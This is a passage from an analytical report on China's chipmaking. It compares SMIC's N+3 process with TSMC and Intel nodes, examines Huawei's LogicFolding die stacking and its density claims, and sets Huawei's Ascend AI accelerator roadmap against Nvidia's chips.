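The most detailed public account of N+3 is a SemiAnalysis teardown from June 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 and photographed them with an electron microscope. They did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. TSMC uses EUV for several layers of N6, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. Comparing the two chips therefore shows how SMIC's work without EUV measures up to a process of the same class that uses it.

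Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that all have the same height and fit together in rows. A cell's area depends on this height and on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. To turn the dimensions into a density, Ahmad and Wagner used a formula known as the Bohr metric. It combines a very simple cell, the two-input NAND gate, with a complicated one, the scan flip-flop, which stores a bit:

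density = 0.6 × (transistors ÷ area of the NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors ÷ area of the flip-flop)

A NAND gate has four transistors and is usually three gate pitches wide. On N+3 it would measure 171 by 228 nm, or about 103 million transistors per square millimetre. Flip-flops pack transistors more tightly, and the weighted average for N+3 is 113.4 million per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6.

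The table gives the main dimensions in nanometres. Chipmakers number the wiring layers from the bottom, starting with M0. The N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | about 40 |
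| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5% density advantage comes entirely from its shorter cell, which required wiring that is harder to make. N6 needs only double patterning for its layers with a pitch of about 40 nm. SMIC's M0 layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too fine for self-aligned double patterning (SADP) but consistent with self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The M0 wires also vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nm in a repeating pattern, as expected from a process that makes four lines out of one.

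SMIC also appears to use SAQP for the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in each transistor. Ahmad and Wagner inferred this from the spacing of the fins in a processor core and in a block of memory. Dividing the 128 nm pitch of a single printed pattern by four would produce both spacings. The fins are taller, narrower and less rounded than those of N6, which should help the gate control the current, but taller and narrower fins are more fragile. The measurements come from only a few slices.

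The rest of the density comes from design-technology co-optimization (DTCO), in which engineers change the layout of the cells and the process together. SMIC has used several of these techniques:

- Each transistor has only two fins. Early finned transistors had three or four. Fewer fins make the cell shorter but the transistor weaker.
- The contact that connects a wire to the gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor. On N6 it sits off to the side, where it takes up extra height.
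- Neighbouring cells have one gate pitch of insulation between them where older processes had two. That saves a quarter of the width of a NAND gate, but a transistor's behaviour now depends more on its neighbours, and the design software has to account for this.
- There are three M1 wires for every two gates. On N6 there is one wire per gate. The extra wires make it easier to connect a small cell, and they complicate the layout and the patterning.

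TSMC also offers N6 customers a second set of cells with three fins per transistor, for the parts of a chip that need speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. They suspect that SMIC has too few customers to support a second set and that Chinese design software is too limited to handle one.

Density figures are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Huawei executive He Tingbo gives 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). That is 37% above the SemiAnalysis figure for the same process. The Bohr metric is also a best case, since it ignores the space real chips lose to wiring and other overheads. Memory in the Kirin's largest caches reached about two-thirds of its theoretical density.

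### How far behind N+3 is

TechInsights had reached a similar verdict six months earlier. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls the process a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 more favorably, as approaching the 5 nm class in performance. The two statements are compatible because one concerns dimensions and the other performance, but of the two, a teardown measures dimensions.

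Sources disagree about where the improvement came from. According to Saleem's summary in *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights found little change in the transistors, including the gate pitch, and progress mainly in the wiring. SemiAnalysis measured a gate pitch and cell height each 9.5% smaller than on N+2, so the two contributed equally to the smaller cell. SemiAnalysis's account is more convincing because it includes the dimensions, while Saleem's is second-hand. The blocks of the chip also shrank by about as much as expected from SemiAnalysis's measurements. The Kirin 9030's middle-sized processor cores take up about 22% less area than their predecessors, with almost the same design.

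The cell dimensions imply that SMIC's N+3 process is about 1.22 times as dense as N+2, which came a little more than two years earlier. At that pace, density doubles about every eight years. TSMC's latest step, from N3E to N2, implies a doubling about every nine years. SMIC is therefore improving about as slowly as TSMC is now, even though TSMC passed SMIC's current density years ago, so SMIC is not catching up much on density alone.

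N5, which SemiAnalysis puts at about 138 MTr/mm², is still about 20% denser than N+3. Huawei was among the first N5 customers in 2020, before TSMC stopped supplying it, so its newest phones in 2025 used a less dense process than its phones from 2020. N+3 falls between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm generations. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3 nm process, which is two generations ahead of N+3, and N2 is three generations ahead. The premise of a gap of "a node or two" is therefore about right for the best AI chips on sale, but it understates the gap with the best process in production.

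SMIC has come closest to TSMC in on-chip memory, which AI chips need in large amounts to keep their arithmetic units busy. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell measures 0.026 square micrometres, while TSMC's N5 and N3E cells both measure about 0.021. The slowdown in scaling has helped SMIC here. TSMC is two generations ahead in logic, but its N3E memory is only about 1.24 times as dense as N+3's. But N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm process, so part of the improvement in N+3 came from correcting that.

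### Why a finer pitch than Intel's does not mean a better process

The SemiAnalysis article got much of its attention by comparing N+3 with 18A, Intel's most advanced process. N+3's M0 pitch is 32.5 nm, about 10% smaller than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison cherry-picked.

M0 carries only short connections inside a cell. Making it finer helps if the transistors and the other wiring layers can also fit into the smaller space. Intel chose a loose pitch for 18A because the process brings power in through the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front carry only signals and don't have to be so close together. Intel estimates that this also raises density by roughly 10%, according to Tom's Hardware. The pitch can go down to 32 nm where a designer wants it.

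On the Bohr metric, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest cells of 18A, which reach roughly 183 MTr/mm². Some news reports got this backwards. Ferra.ru's *Процессор Huawei Kirin 9030 обошел аналоги Intel по плотности транзисторов* (2026), a Russian report from the day after the teardown, states that SMIC's transistor density is about 10% higher than Intel's. That figure is actually how much smaller SMIC's pitch is on one layer.

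### How much of the efficiency gap is due to the process

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier, but its energy efficiency is much further behind. Huawei's fastest core uses 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core uses 1 watt and is 20% faster in integer arithmetic, so it does 5.4 times as much integer work per watt.

SMIC is responsible for only part of that. Another cause is that Huawei's core is the one it built for speed, while Apple's is built to save energy. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, which raises power steeply, so any core becomes wasteful near its top speed.

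Apple's M1 offers a fairer comparison. Its fast core, which dates from 2020 and uses TSMC's N5 process, draws about the same 4.5 watts as Huawei's but is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design. The remaining factor of 1.16 (1.57 ÷ 1.35) comes from a higher clock speed at the same power, and the process probably explains most of this 16%. The effects of design and process can't be fully separated, because a core that does more per cycle needs more transistors, which a denser process provides. But the comparison weakens Xie's claim of 5 nm performance, since a real 5 nm core from five years earlier is much faster at equal power.

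TSMC's own figures give another estimate of how much of the gap comes from the manufacturing process. A given circuit uses about half as much power on N3E, a 3 nm process, as on N7, a 7 nm process. Apple's current chips use a 3 nm process, so if SMIC's N+3 is about as efficient as N7, the process would account for a factor of about two in the gap. Core design and the choice of clock speed would account for the remaining factor of about 2.7.

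That estimate may make SMIC look more advanced than it is. The teardown shows that N+3 matches N6 in density but does not measure how much power the transistors need at a given speed. The Kirin's cores give mixed evidence. From N+2 to N+3, the smallest cores became 45% more efficient in integer arithmetic, while the middle cores became 7% less efficient. Neither kind held its rated top speed in tests, which suggests trouble with heat, power or stability.

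For AI chips, the factor of two matters most. Huawei's phone cores have little to do with how well it designs AI accelerators, but an accelerator's arithmetic units would use the same transistors. If the two were equally well designed, an accelerator made on N+3 would need about twice as much power as one made on TSMC's 3 nm process to do the same calculations.

### What could come after N+3

Ahmad and Wagner also estimate what SMIC could do next without EUV. They call two possible steps N+4 and N+5, though SMIC has announced neither.

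| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (estimate) | N+5 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height (nm) | 228 | 198 | 170 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Density (MTr/mm² of silicon) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Similar in density to | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A's high-performance cells |

For N+4, SMIC would remove one of the five M0 wires that run through each cell and move the cell's two types of transistor closer together. Intel and TSMC have both reduced this transistor spacing. The shorter cell would require an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, down from 40 nm.

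This small change would be expensive because M2 would have to move from SADP to SAQP. SADP halves the printed pitch, so a 40 nm layer is printed at 80 nm, which requires a k1 of 0.28 by the Rayleigh formula. SMIC's 38 nm M1 layer already requires a k1 of 0.27. A 35 nm layer would have to be printed at 70 nm, which is below the physical limit of 71 nm. M1 would shrink to 36 nm and probably need SAQP as well, unless SMIC went back to one wire per gate and accepted less flexible cells.

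N+5 would depend on moving the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. The wires on the front could then be slightly further apart, and the cell could shrink to 170 nm. But SMIC would have to thin each wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, line up the new patterns with those on the front, and build a second set of wiring. Ahmad and Wagner think the resulting chips would cost far more than chips of similar density from the leading chipmakers.

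Both densities are N+3's figure multiplied by the ratio of its cell area to the smaller cell's. For N+4, (228 × 57) ÷ (198 × 54) is 1.22, and 1.22 × 113.4 is about 138. These estimates are probably too high, because they are right only if designers could fill the smaller cells just as well with fewer wires to connect them.

N+4 would add about as much density as N+3 did, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer. If it took three years, SMIC would match TSMC's N5 in late 2028, more than eight years after TSMC started producing it. SMIC's N+2 came about five years after TSMC's first 7 nm process, which had a similar density, so the lag would be growing even while TSMC slows down.

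A lagging chipmaker reaches its limit sooner because it has fewer ways to improve. When multi-patterning became too cumbersome, TSMC switched to EUV, which printed fine lines in fewer steps, and then added layout techniques. SMIC had to use many of those techniques at N+3 just to match TSMC's N6, so it cannot gain from them again. Each further shrink requires SAQP on another layer.

Ahmad and Wagner note that a gate pitch of 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV, and the 53 nm pitch of SMIC's N+5 would be only 10% above that. SMIC could come close to the leaders in gate pitch because the leaders have nearly stopped shrinking it. The difference between them is mostly in cell height, which depends on how closely a factory can pack wires and fins.

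SMIC's patent application suggests that it is at least considering much finer wiring than Ahmad and Wagner assume. With a 24 nm pitch, chentfred calculates a cell height of 156 nm, which is within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes. If SMIC combined that with a 54 nm gate pitch, the same scaling would give about 175 MTr/mm², close to the densest cells of 18A. A patent application is a long way from a working process, though. The transistors would also have to fit into the smaller cell, and chentfred reads the application as an attempt to make layouts more flexible at the expense of density. Still, the application is a good reason to treat the density limit as a matter of cost and yield, since DUV light can make the lines and a government that wants the chips badly enough could pay for them.

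No process newer than N+3 had turned up in a product by early December 2026. Huawei's latest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the video channel Geekerwan took the chip apart and found two dies, one made on N+3 and the other on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. According to TechNode (2026), Huawei says it increased the chip's density without relying on conventional shrinking. It stacked the two dies, the method it calls LogicFolding.

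## Stacking two layers of logic to raise density

The third premise of the catch-up argument is that more silicon can make up for weaker transistors. Huawei's boldest attempt at this is LogicFolding, which splits one processor's circuits between two dies bonded face to face. Huawei introduced it with a new theory of how to measure progress in chips.

### Delay as the measure of progress

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the theory in late May 2026 at ISCAS, a circuit engineering conference, and published it as *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) on ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint site. She argues that the industry should judge progress by how long signals take rather than by transistor size.

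Huawei calls this the tau scaling law, after the Greek letter engineers use for the time constant of a circuit. For a wire, τ = R × C. The resistance R limits how fast charge can flow, and the capacitance C determines how much charge the wire needs before the far end switches. The smaller τ is, the sooner the signal arrives. He Tingbo applies the idea to transistors, circuits, chips and whole data centres, with one rule for all of them:

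next τ = present τ ÷ α

In her account, α is about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI.

That makes it more a goal than a law, since α can be almost anything. The history behind it is also selective. He Tingbo writes that smaller transistors were valuable because they saved time, but in Rieger's calculation, lower power and smaller area each contributed more than faster switching did. Shorter delays do not automatically provide either.

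### How folding shortens wires

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, storage circuits called flip-flops release their bits, which pass through a chain of logic gates to the next flip-flops. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits the clock speed.

Much of the delay on that path comes from wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers add amplifiers, called buffers, to speed up long wires, but buffers take up space and use power. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports Huawei's figure that wiring and communication cause over 70% of the delay in a modern one-megabit block of on-chip memory.

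Folding brings distant parts of a circuit closer together. If a square block is split across two layers, each layer needs half the area, so the block's sides shrink to 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, of their old length. Wires that cross the block should become about 29% shorter, close to the 30% that He Tingbo reports for a representative processor core. Further layers would help less. A third would bring the total reduction to 42% and a fourth to 50%.

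A designer can use the time saved to raise the clock speed, or keep the old speed and lower the voltage. Lowering the voltage slows the transistors but saves a lot of power, because power depends on the square of the voltage. In Huawei's tests, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, the folded chip's core matched its predecessor's performance at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. The lower voltage alone would cut power by 33%, since (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² is 0.67. Huawei reports a cut of 41%. Shorter wires and fewer buffers could explain the difference, because they leave less capacitance to charge.

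### Joining the dies

Folding needs very dense connections between the dies, which hybrid bonding provides. A factory polishes two wafers flat, each with small copper pads set into an insulating surface. It presses the wafers together so that the insulating surfaces stick, then heats them until the facing pads fuse.

The pads in Huawei's first folded chip have a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, about twice the 0.72-micrometre pitch of the wires they connect to. He Tingbo puts the practical limit at roughly three times the wire pitch. With coarser pads, signals would have to travel too far sideways to reach one, which would cancel some of the distance that folding saves.

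At a 1.5 micrometre pitch, about 54 million pads would fit on a die of the chip's size, which is consistent with Huawei's figure of more than 50 million. Only 10–15% of the pads carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). Most of the others help distribute power. Huawei has test chips with a 1 micrometre pitch and plans to reach 0.72 micrometres within three years.

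Export controls also affected the choice of bonding method. TechSoda explains that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that place individual dies on a wafer. Machines that bond two whole wafers are easier to get, from Austria's EV Group and increasingly from Chinese toolmakers. Huawei uses the whole-wafer method. Its drawbacks are that the dies on both wafers must be the same size and the factory cannot discard bad dies before bonding.

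### The Kirin 9050 Pro

The first folded chip on sale was the Kirin 9050 Pro, called the Kirin 2026 in He Tingbo's papers. It appeared on September 7, 2026, in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone, and then in the most expensive Mate 90 models. The table combines the specifications in 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) with the power measurements that TrendForce reports. All the figures are Huawei's own and compare the chip with its predecessor. The NPU is the part of the chip that runs neural networks.

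| | Peak speed | Power at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest processor core | clock up 12.7% | 41% lower |
| Graphics processor | performance up 40% | 58% lower |
| NPU | operations per second up 140% | 66% lower |

Huawei has not described these savings consistently. The first version of He Tingbo's paper gave the 41% as a gain in power efficiency, and 凤凰网 repeats that wording from Huawei's November announcement. In July, He Tingbo changed it to a 41% reduction in power at equal performance. That is a much larger improvement, because using 41% less power means 69% more work per watt. The July wording fits Huawei's other measurements better. The core takes up 62.5% of its old area, so 41% less power would lower its power per square millimetre by 5.6% (0.59 ÷ 0.625 = 0.944). *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports the same 5.6%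 reduction.

IT之家 reports that photographs from Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis firm, show two dies, each measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 square millimetres. One holds mainly logic and the other mainly cache, the memory that keeps data close to the processor.

The two dies are more closely integrated than that division suggests. Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and found that every major block spans both dies, according to Bùi. In the fastest core, most of the units that do calculations are on the upper die, and the caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The design resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which bonds an extra cache die to a processor, but has much denser connections.

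That is still less ambitious than the theory, in which the gates of a single path alternate between layers. He Tingbo herself calls this first version conservative and says it folds only selected critical paths. The Kirin 9050 Pro is good evidence that Huawei can mass-produce densely bonded dies, but weaker evidence that it can split logic between two layers on a large scale.

Bùi called Geekerwan's results "impressive". Bernstein, a research firm, estimates that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap to Apple in mobile chips from about four years to three, IT之家 reports. But Huawei used far more silicon to do so. The two dies total 241 square millimetres, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030 that Ahmad and Wagner took apart.

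### Density per footprint and per area of silicon

Huawei says folding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm², an increase of 53.5%. The 238 figure makes the chip's transistors look better than they are, because Huawei uses a generous formula and counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of only one.

He Tingbo gives the formula as:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

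It assumes that every slot one gate pitch wide and one cell high contains two working transistors. Real cells leave some slots partly empty, for instance to insulate neighbouring cells from each other. The Bohr metric, which is based on real cells, gives an average of about 1.47 transistors per slot on N+3.

This explains why Huawei's figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is higher than the teardown's. With the measured gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, Huawei's formula gives 154 MTr/mm², close to its official 155. The Bohr metric gives 113.4 for the same transistors. Wu Zihao, a semiconductor consultant quoted in Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), found that Huawei's method inflates density by 35.7%. Corrected for this, the folded chip's density would be 175 MTr/mm² instead of 238.

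Both 238 and 175 are densities per package footprint, the area the stack covers when seen from above. The stack contains two layers of silicon, so its density per area of silicon is half as high:

| MTr/mm² | Kirin 9030 Pro (one die) | Kirin 9050 Pro (two dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's formula, per footprint | 155 | 238 |
| Huawei's formula, per area of silicon | 155 | 119 |
| Bohr metric, per footprint | 113 | 175 |
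| Bohr metric, per area of silicon | 113 | 88 |

By either formula, the folded chip has fewer transistors per square millimetre of silicon than its predecessor. One reason is that the lower die uses SMIC's older N+2 process. Another is that about 80,000 vertical copper connections run through the lower die to carry power and signals to the upper one, and Bùi reports that the space around them takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. The density figures are all theoretical, and they are a poor guide to a die full of cache because both formulas describe logic cells.

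Huawei's gain in footprint density is real, because it fits more circuitry in a phone or an AI chip's package and shortens the distance signals must travel. But folding lowers density per area of silicon, so a factory must process more wafers to produce the same amount of circuitry.

Ahmad and Wagner apply the footprint method to AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator that places a die made on TSMC's N2 process on top of one made on N3P. They get a density of 460 MTr/mm² for 2026, 2.6 times the 175 MTr/mm² of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. Even with stacking, then, Huawei remains behind companies that can stack better transistors.

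The same corrections apply to Huawei's best-known target, a density "equivalent" to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. He Tingbo gives the target as more than 400 MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula, although another passage in her paper gives a period running to 2035. Ahmad and Wagner convert it to 295 MTr/mm² on the Bohr metric, well below what the MI450X already reaches. TSMC plans to make 1.4 nm chips in 2028, three years before Huawei's 2031 target, and its density figures are for a single layer.

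Huawei would probably need a third layer to reach that density. The Kirin 9050 Pro's density of 175 is about 85% of the sum of the densities of its two processes, N+3 (113) and N+2 (93). At that rate, three layers of N+3 would reach about 290. Two layers of N+5, a hypothetical process with backside wiring, would reach about 280. Ahmad and Wagner expect a jump between 2030 and 2031 that implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or very aggressive shrinking with DUV.

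More layers also bring diminishing returns. A second full layer can raise footprint density by at most 100%, a third by 50% and a fourth by 33%, but each needs another layer of finished silicon.

### Heat

Two layers of transistors produce heat in the space of one, and heat from the layer further from the cooler has to pass through the other. He Tingbo addressed this problem in a September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* She argues that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so a chip with shorter wires produces less heat. Her strongest example is the NPU, where power per square millimetre fell by 73% at equal performance, according to TrendForce.

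Most of the NPU's power saving probably comes from lower voltage rather than shorter wires. The NPU performs the same 29 trillion operations per second at a clock speed 63% lower, so it must do about 2.7 times as much work per cycle, presumably with more arithmetic units. The slower clock lets the voltage fall from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. If each unit has the same capacitance as before, the extra units and the slower clock cancel out, and power falls with the square of the voltage, or by about 58%. That accounts for most of the 66% saving, and a larger flat chip could have saved that much too.

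This supports the premise that more silicon can make up for weaker transistors. But Huawei saves energy by using many more arithmetic units to do the same amount of work, and a company short of advanced wafers can't do that for every chip.

The processor core has much less thermal room. Its power per square millimetre fell by only 5.6% at the old level of performance. As an illustration, suppose the core needs the old 1.1 volts to reach its new top clock speed. It would then use about the same total power as before in 62.5% of the area, producing almost 60% more heat per square millimetre. TrendForce reports that He Tingbo makes the same general point. Tau scaling concerns time and not energy, so a designer who uses all the saved time for speed may increase power.

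### Yield and design software

Bonding whole wafers multiplies the losses, because a stack works only if both dies do. Hypothetically, if 80% of the upper dies and 90% of the lower ones worked, and bonding never failed, 72% of the stacks would work. He Tingbo says the folded chip's yield is already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin. That is possible, since each die is smaller than the Kirin 9030's and half of them come from the older N+2 process. IT之家 notes that Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. This is weak evidence that the yield of complete packages is still low, because phone makers often reserve their best chip for their best models anyway.

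Design software may be a bigger obstacle to folding than bonding is. Existing programs arrange cells on a flat surface. To fold a circuit fully, they would have to assign each cell to a layer and check the timing of paths that cross between dies. The two wafers may come from different batches or even different processes, so their transistors do not run at exactly the same speed. Every vertical connection also adds delay, so folding helps only where it saves more time than these connections add. He Tingbo calls new design software the most important investment of the next decade and says Huawei has preliminary tools. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype for LogicFolding.

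### Whether it is new, and whether rivals can copy it

In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026), Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights writes that Huawei has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He says the underlying ideas are five decades old and made little progress because of cost and heat. TSMC proposed its own dense stacking technology, SoIC, in 2018 and began mass production in 2022, according to Caixin.

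Hutcheson is right about the general idea, but splitting a single logic block between dies is harder than stacking complete blocks. He is most uncertain about how good China's design software has become, and he thinks the industry that makes it could be very disruptive.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang took a milder view. According to All About Industries, he called LogicFolding "certainly a breakthrough for Huawei" but not necessarily a threat to TSMC, since Taiwan has worked on stacking and hybrid bonding for many years. Huang is not neutral, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and Huawei competes with Nvidia, but AMD's products support his point about stacking.

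Whether the leaders can also stack matters more to the catch-up argument than whether the idea is original. Stacking multiplies the density of whatever process a company has, so the gap in footprint density narrows if Huawei stacks two layers while its rivals use one, but returns to roughly its original size if both stack two. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to ship in 2028 with at least two layers of logic, reportedly made on TSMC's A16 process. That would give it more than 500 MTr/mm² of footprint, compared with 137 for a Huawei AI chip made on one layer of N+4.

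Huawei could still gain if cost or heat delayed the leaders. It has a stronger reason than they do to accept high costs, because it cannot buy better transistors. But heat would constrain Huawei's AI chips at least as much as Nvidia's.

### No Ascend chip uses it yet

Huawei does not yet use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI accelerators. He Tingbo plans to introduce it with the Ascend 990 around 2030 (Caixin reports 2030 or 2031). Until then, Ascend chips will use side-by-side dies and more conventional stacking. Caixin also reports that Huawei has applied folding to a server processor, the Kunpeng 950, with a projected density gain of 33%.

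Folding is attractive for AI in the long term because it could bring in data and power as well as raise density. In today's packages, memory and external links connect along the edges of the logic die. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge for connections. He Tingbo wants to move memory, power delivery and optical links onto the die's upper and lower surfaces, so that connections grow as fast as arithmetic.

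Logic stacking is much easier to start with in a phone chip than in a data-centre accelerator. A phone chip runs on a few watts, while an accelerator uses hundreds or more and may run near full load for months. The Kirin's largest power savings came from running its circuits slowly at low voltage, and an accelerator run that way would need more silicon to deliver the same performance.

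## Larger packages and clusters in place of faster chips

Until LogicFolding reaches its AI accelerators, Huawei has to add silicon side by side, first within a package and then by joining many packages into one machine. The output of such a machine is the product of five factors:

output = arithmetic units per die × dies per package × packages × clock speed × share of time the units are busy

With weaker transistors, a die holds fewer processing units and runs at a lower clock speed for the same power. Huawei can compensate by using more dies and more packages, but this takes more silicon, electricity and networking, and the processing units tend to spend more time idle as the machine grows.

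In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) told Huawei's annual conference that mainland China would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time" and that Huawei was responding by building very large machines.

### More silicon in each package

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two dies in one package. BestHub identifies them as dies from the older 910B, so the 910C doubled its predecessor's arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two dies share eight stacks of memory and exchange data over a fast link inside the package.

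The next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, Epoch AI reports. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends on SMIC, which gets more working chips from a wafer if the dies are small.

This made the 950 slower than its predecessor, the 910C, in the number formats they share. At 16 bits, the 910C performs about 0.78 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second), while the supercomputing engineer Lockwood lists 0.55 for the fastest version of the 950. The gap is roughly 30% at both 16 and 8 bits. The 950 is about 16% faster per square millimetre at 16 bits, so it is slower overall because it uses less silicon. It also adds 4-bit arithmetic and much faster links to other chips.

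Huawei plans to reverse the shrinkage. The 960 is due to double the 950's arithmetic throughput on the same N+3 process, which would take about 1,600 square millimetres of logic if the design and clock speed stayed the same. The 970 is supposed to reach 3.6 times the 950's 8-bit speed, probably on N+4, which is only about 20% denser than N+3. Getting the remaining factor of three from area alone would take 2,400 square millimetres of logic, almost three times the largest die a lithography machine can expose.

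The plan has a precedent in Nvidia's Blackwell, which already has two dies of that size. But one bad joint can ruin a package of several good dies, and the loss grows with the value of the contents. Nvidia's packages are growing too. TSMC plans to increase the maximum package size from 5.5 times the exposure limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, counting memory as well as logic.

### The Ascend roadmap beside Nvidia's chips

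Huawei updated its roadmap in September 2026 and moved the first version of the 960 forward by three quarters. The figures for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. Speeds are peak figures without sparsity. Some are calculated from whole-system totals, and the 910B's speed and bandwidth are half the 910C's.

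| Chip | Date | Status | 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | Shipped | 2.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 W |
| Ascend 910B | by 2024 | Shipped | 0.75 | 64 | 1.6 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | Shipped | 5.0 | 192 | 8 | 2.0 kW with its share of the system |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | Shipped | 1.5 | 128 | 3.2 | 1.5 kW with its share of the system |
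| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | Shipped | 4.5 | 288 | 8 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | Shipped | 0.8–0.9 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | under 600 W (slower version, on a card) |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | Entering use | about 17 | 288 | 22 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | Entering use | 1.0 | 144 | 4 | – |
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | Planned | 2 | 288 | 9.6 | – |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | Planned | 2 | 192 | 2.4 | – |
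| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Planned | 3.6 | 288 | 14.4 | – |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Planned | 7.2 | 384 | 38.4 | – |

The letters PR and DT mark chip versions for different work. To answer a question, a language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a step called prefill that needs a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This step, called decode, depends more on memory bandwidth because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. PR chips have slower, cheaper memory and suit prefill, while DT chips suit decode and training.

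Huawei's lag behind Nvidia depends on the measure. The 960DT would match the H100's 8-bit speed almost five years after the H100's launch. Its memory bandwidth would exceed the B200's little more than two years after the B200's launch, provided Huawei can get the memory. In 4-bit arithmetic, the 970's planned 14 petaflops would slightly exceed the 13.5 that Epoch AI gives for the B300, a lag of about three years. At 8 bits, the 970 would still be slower than the B200 of 2024. Part of Huawei's planned progress therefore comes from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the B300.

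The earlier launch helps Huawei. Before the new roadmap, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The 960DT's 4 petaflops would cut that to about nine times, based on the 35 petaflops that Epoch AI's ratio implies for Rubin. With the 50 petaflops that SemiAnalysis reports, the advantage would be 12.5 times. Volume production may come later than the launch, however, and Peddie (2026) cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the numbers still need to be confirmed in a datasheet.

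### CloudMatrix 384

In most AI clusters, a small group of chips shares very fast links, and a slower network connects the groups. Huawei makes the fast group much larger and calls it a supernode or SuperPoD.

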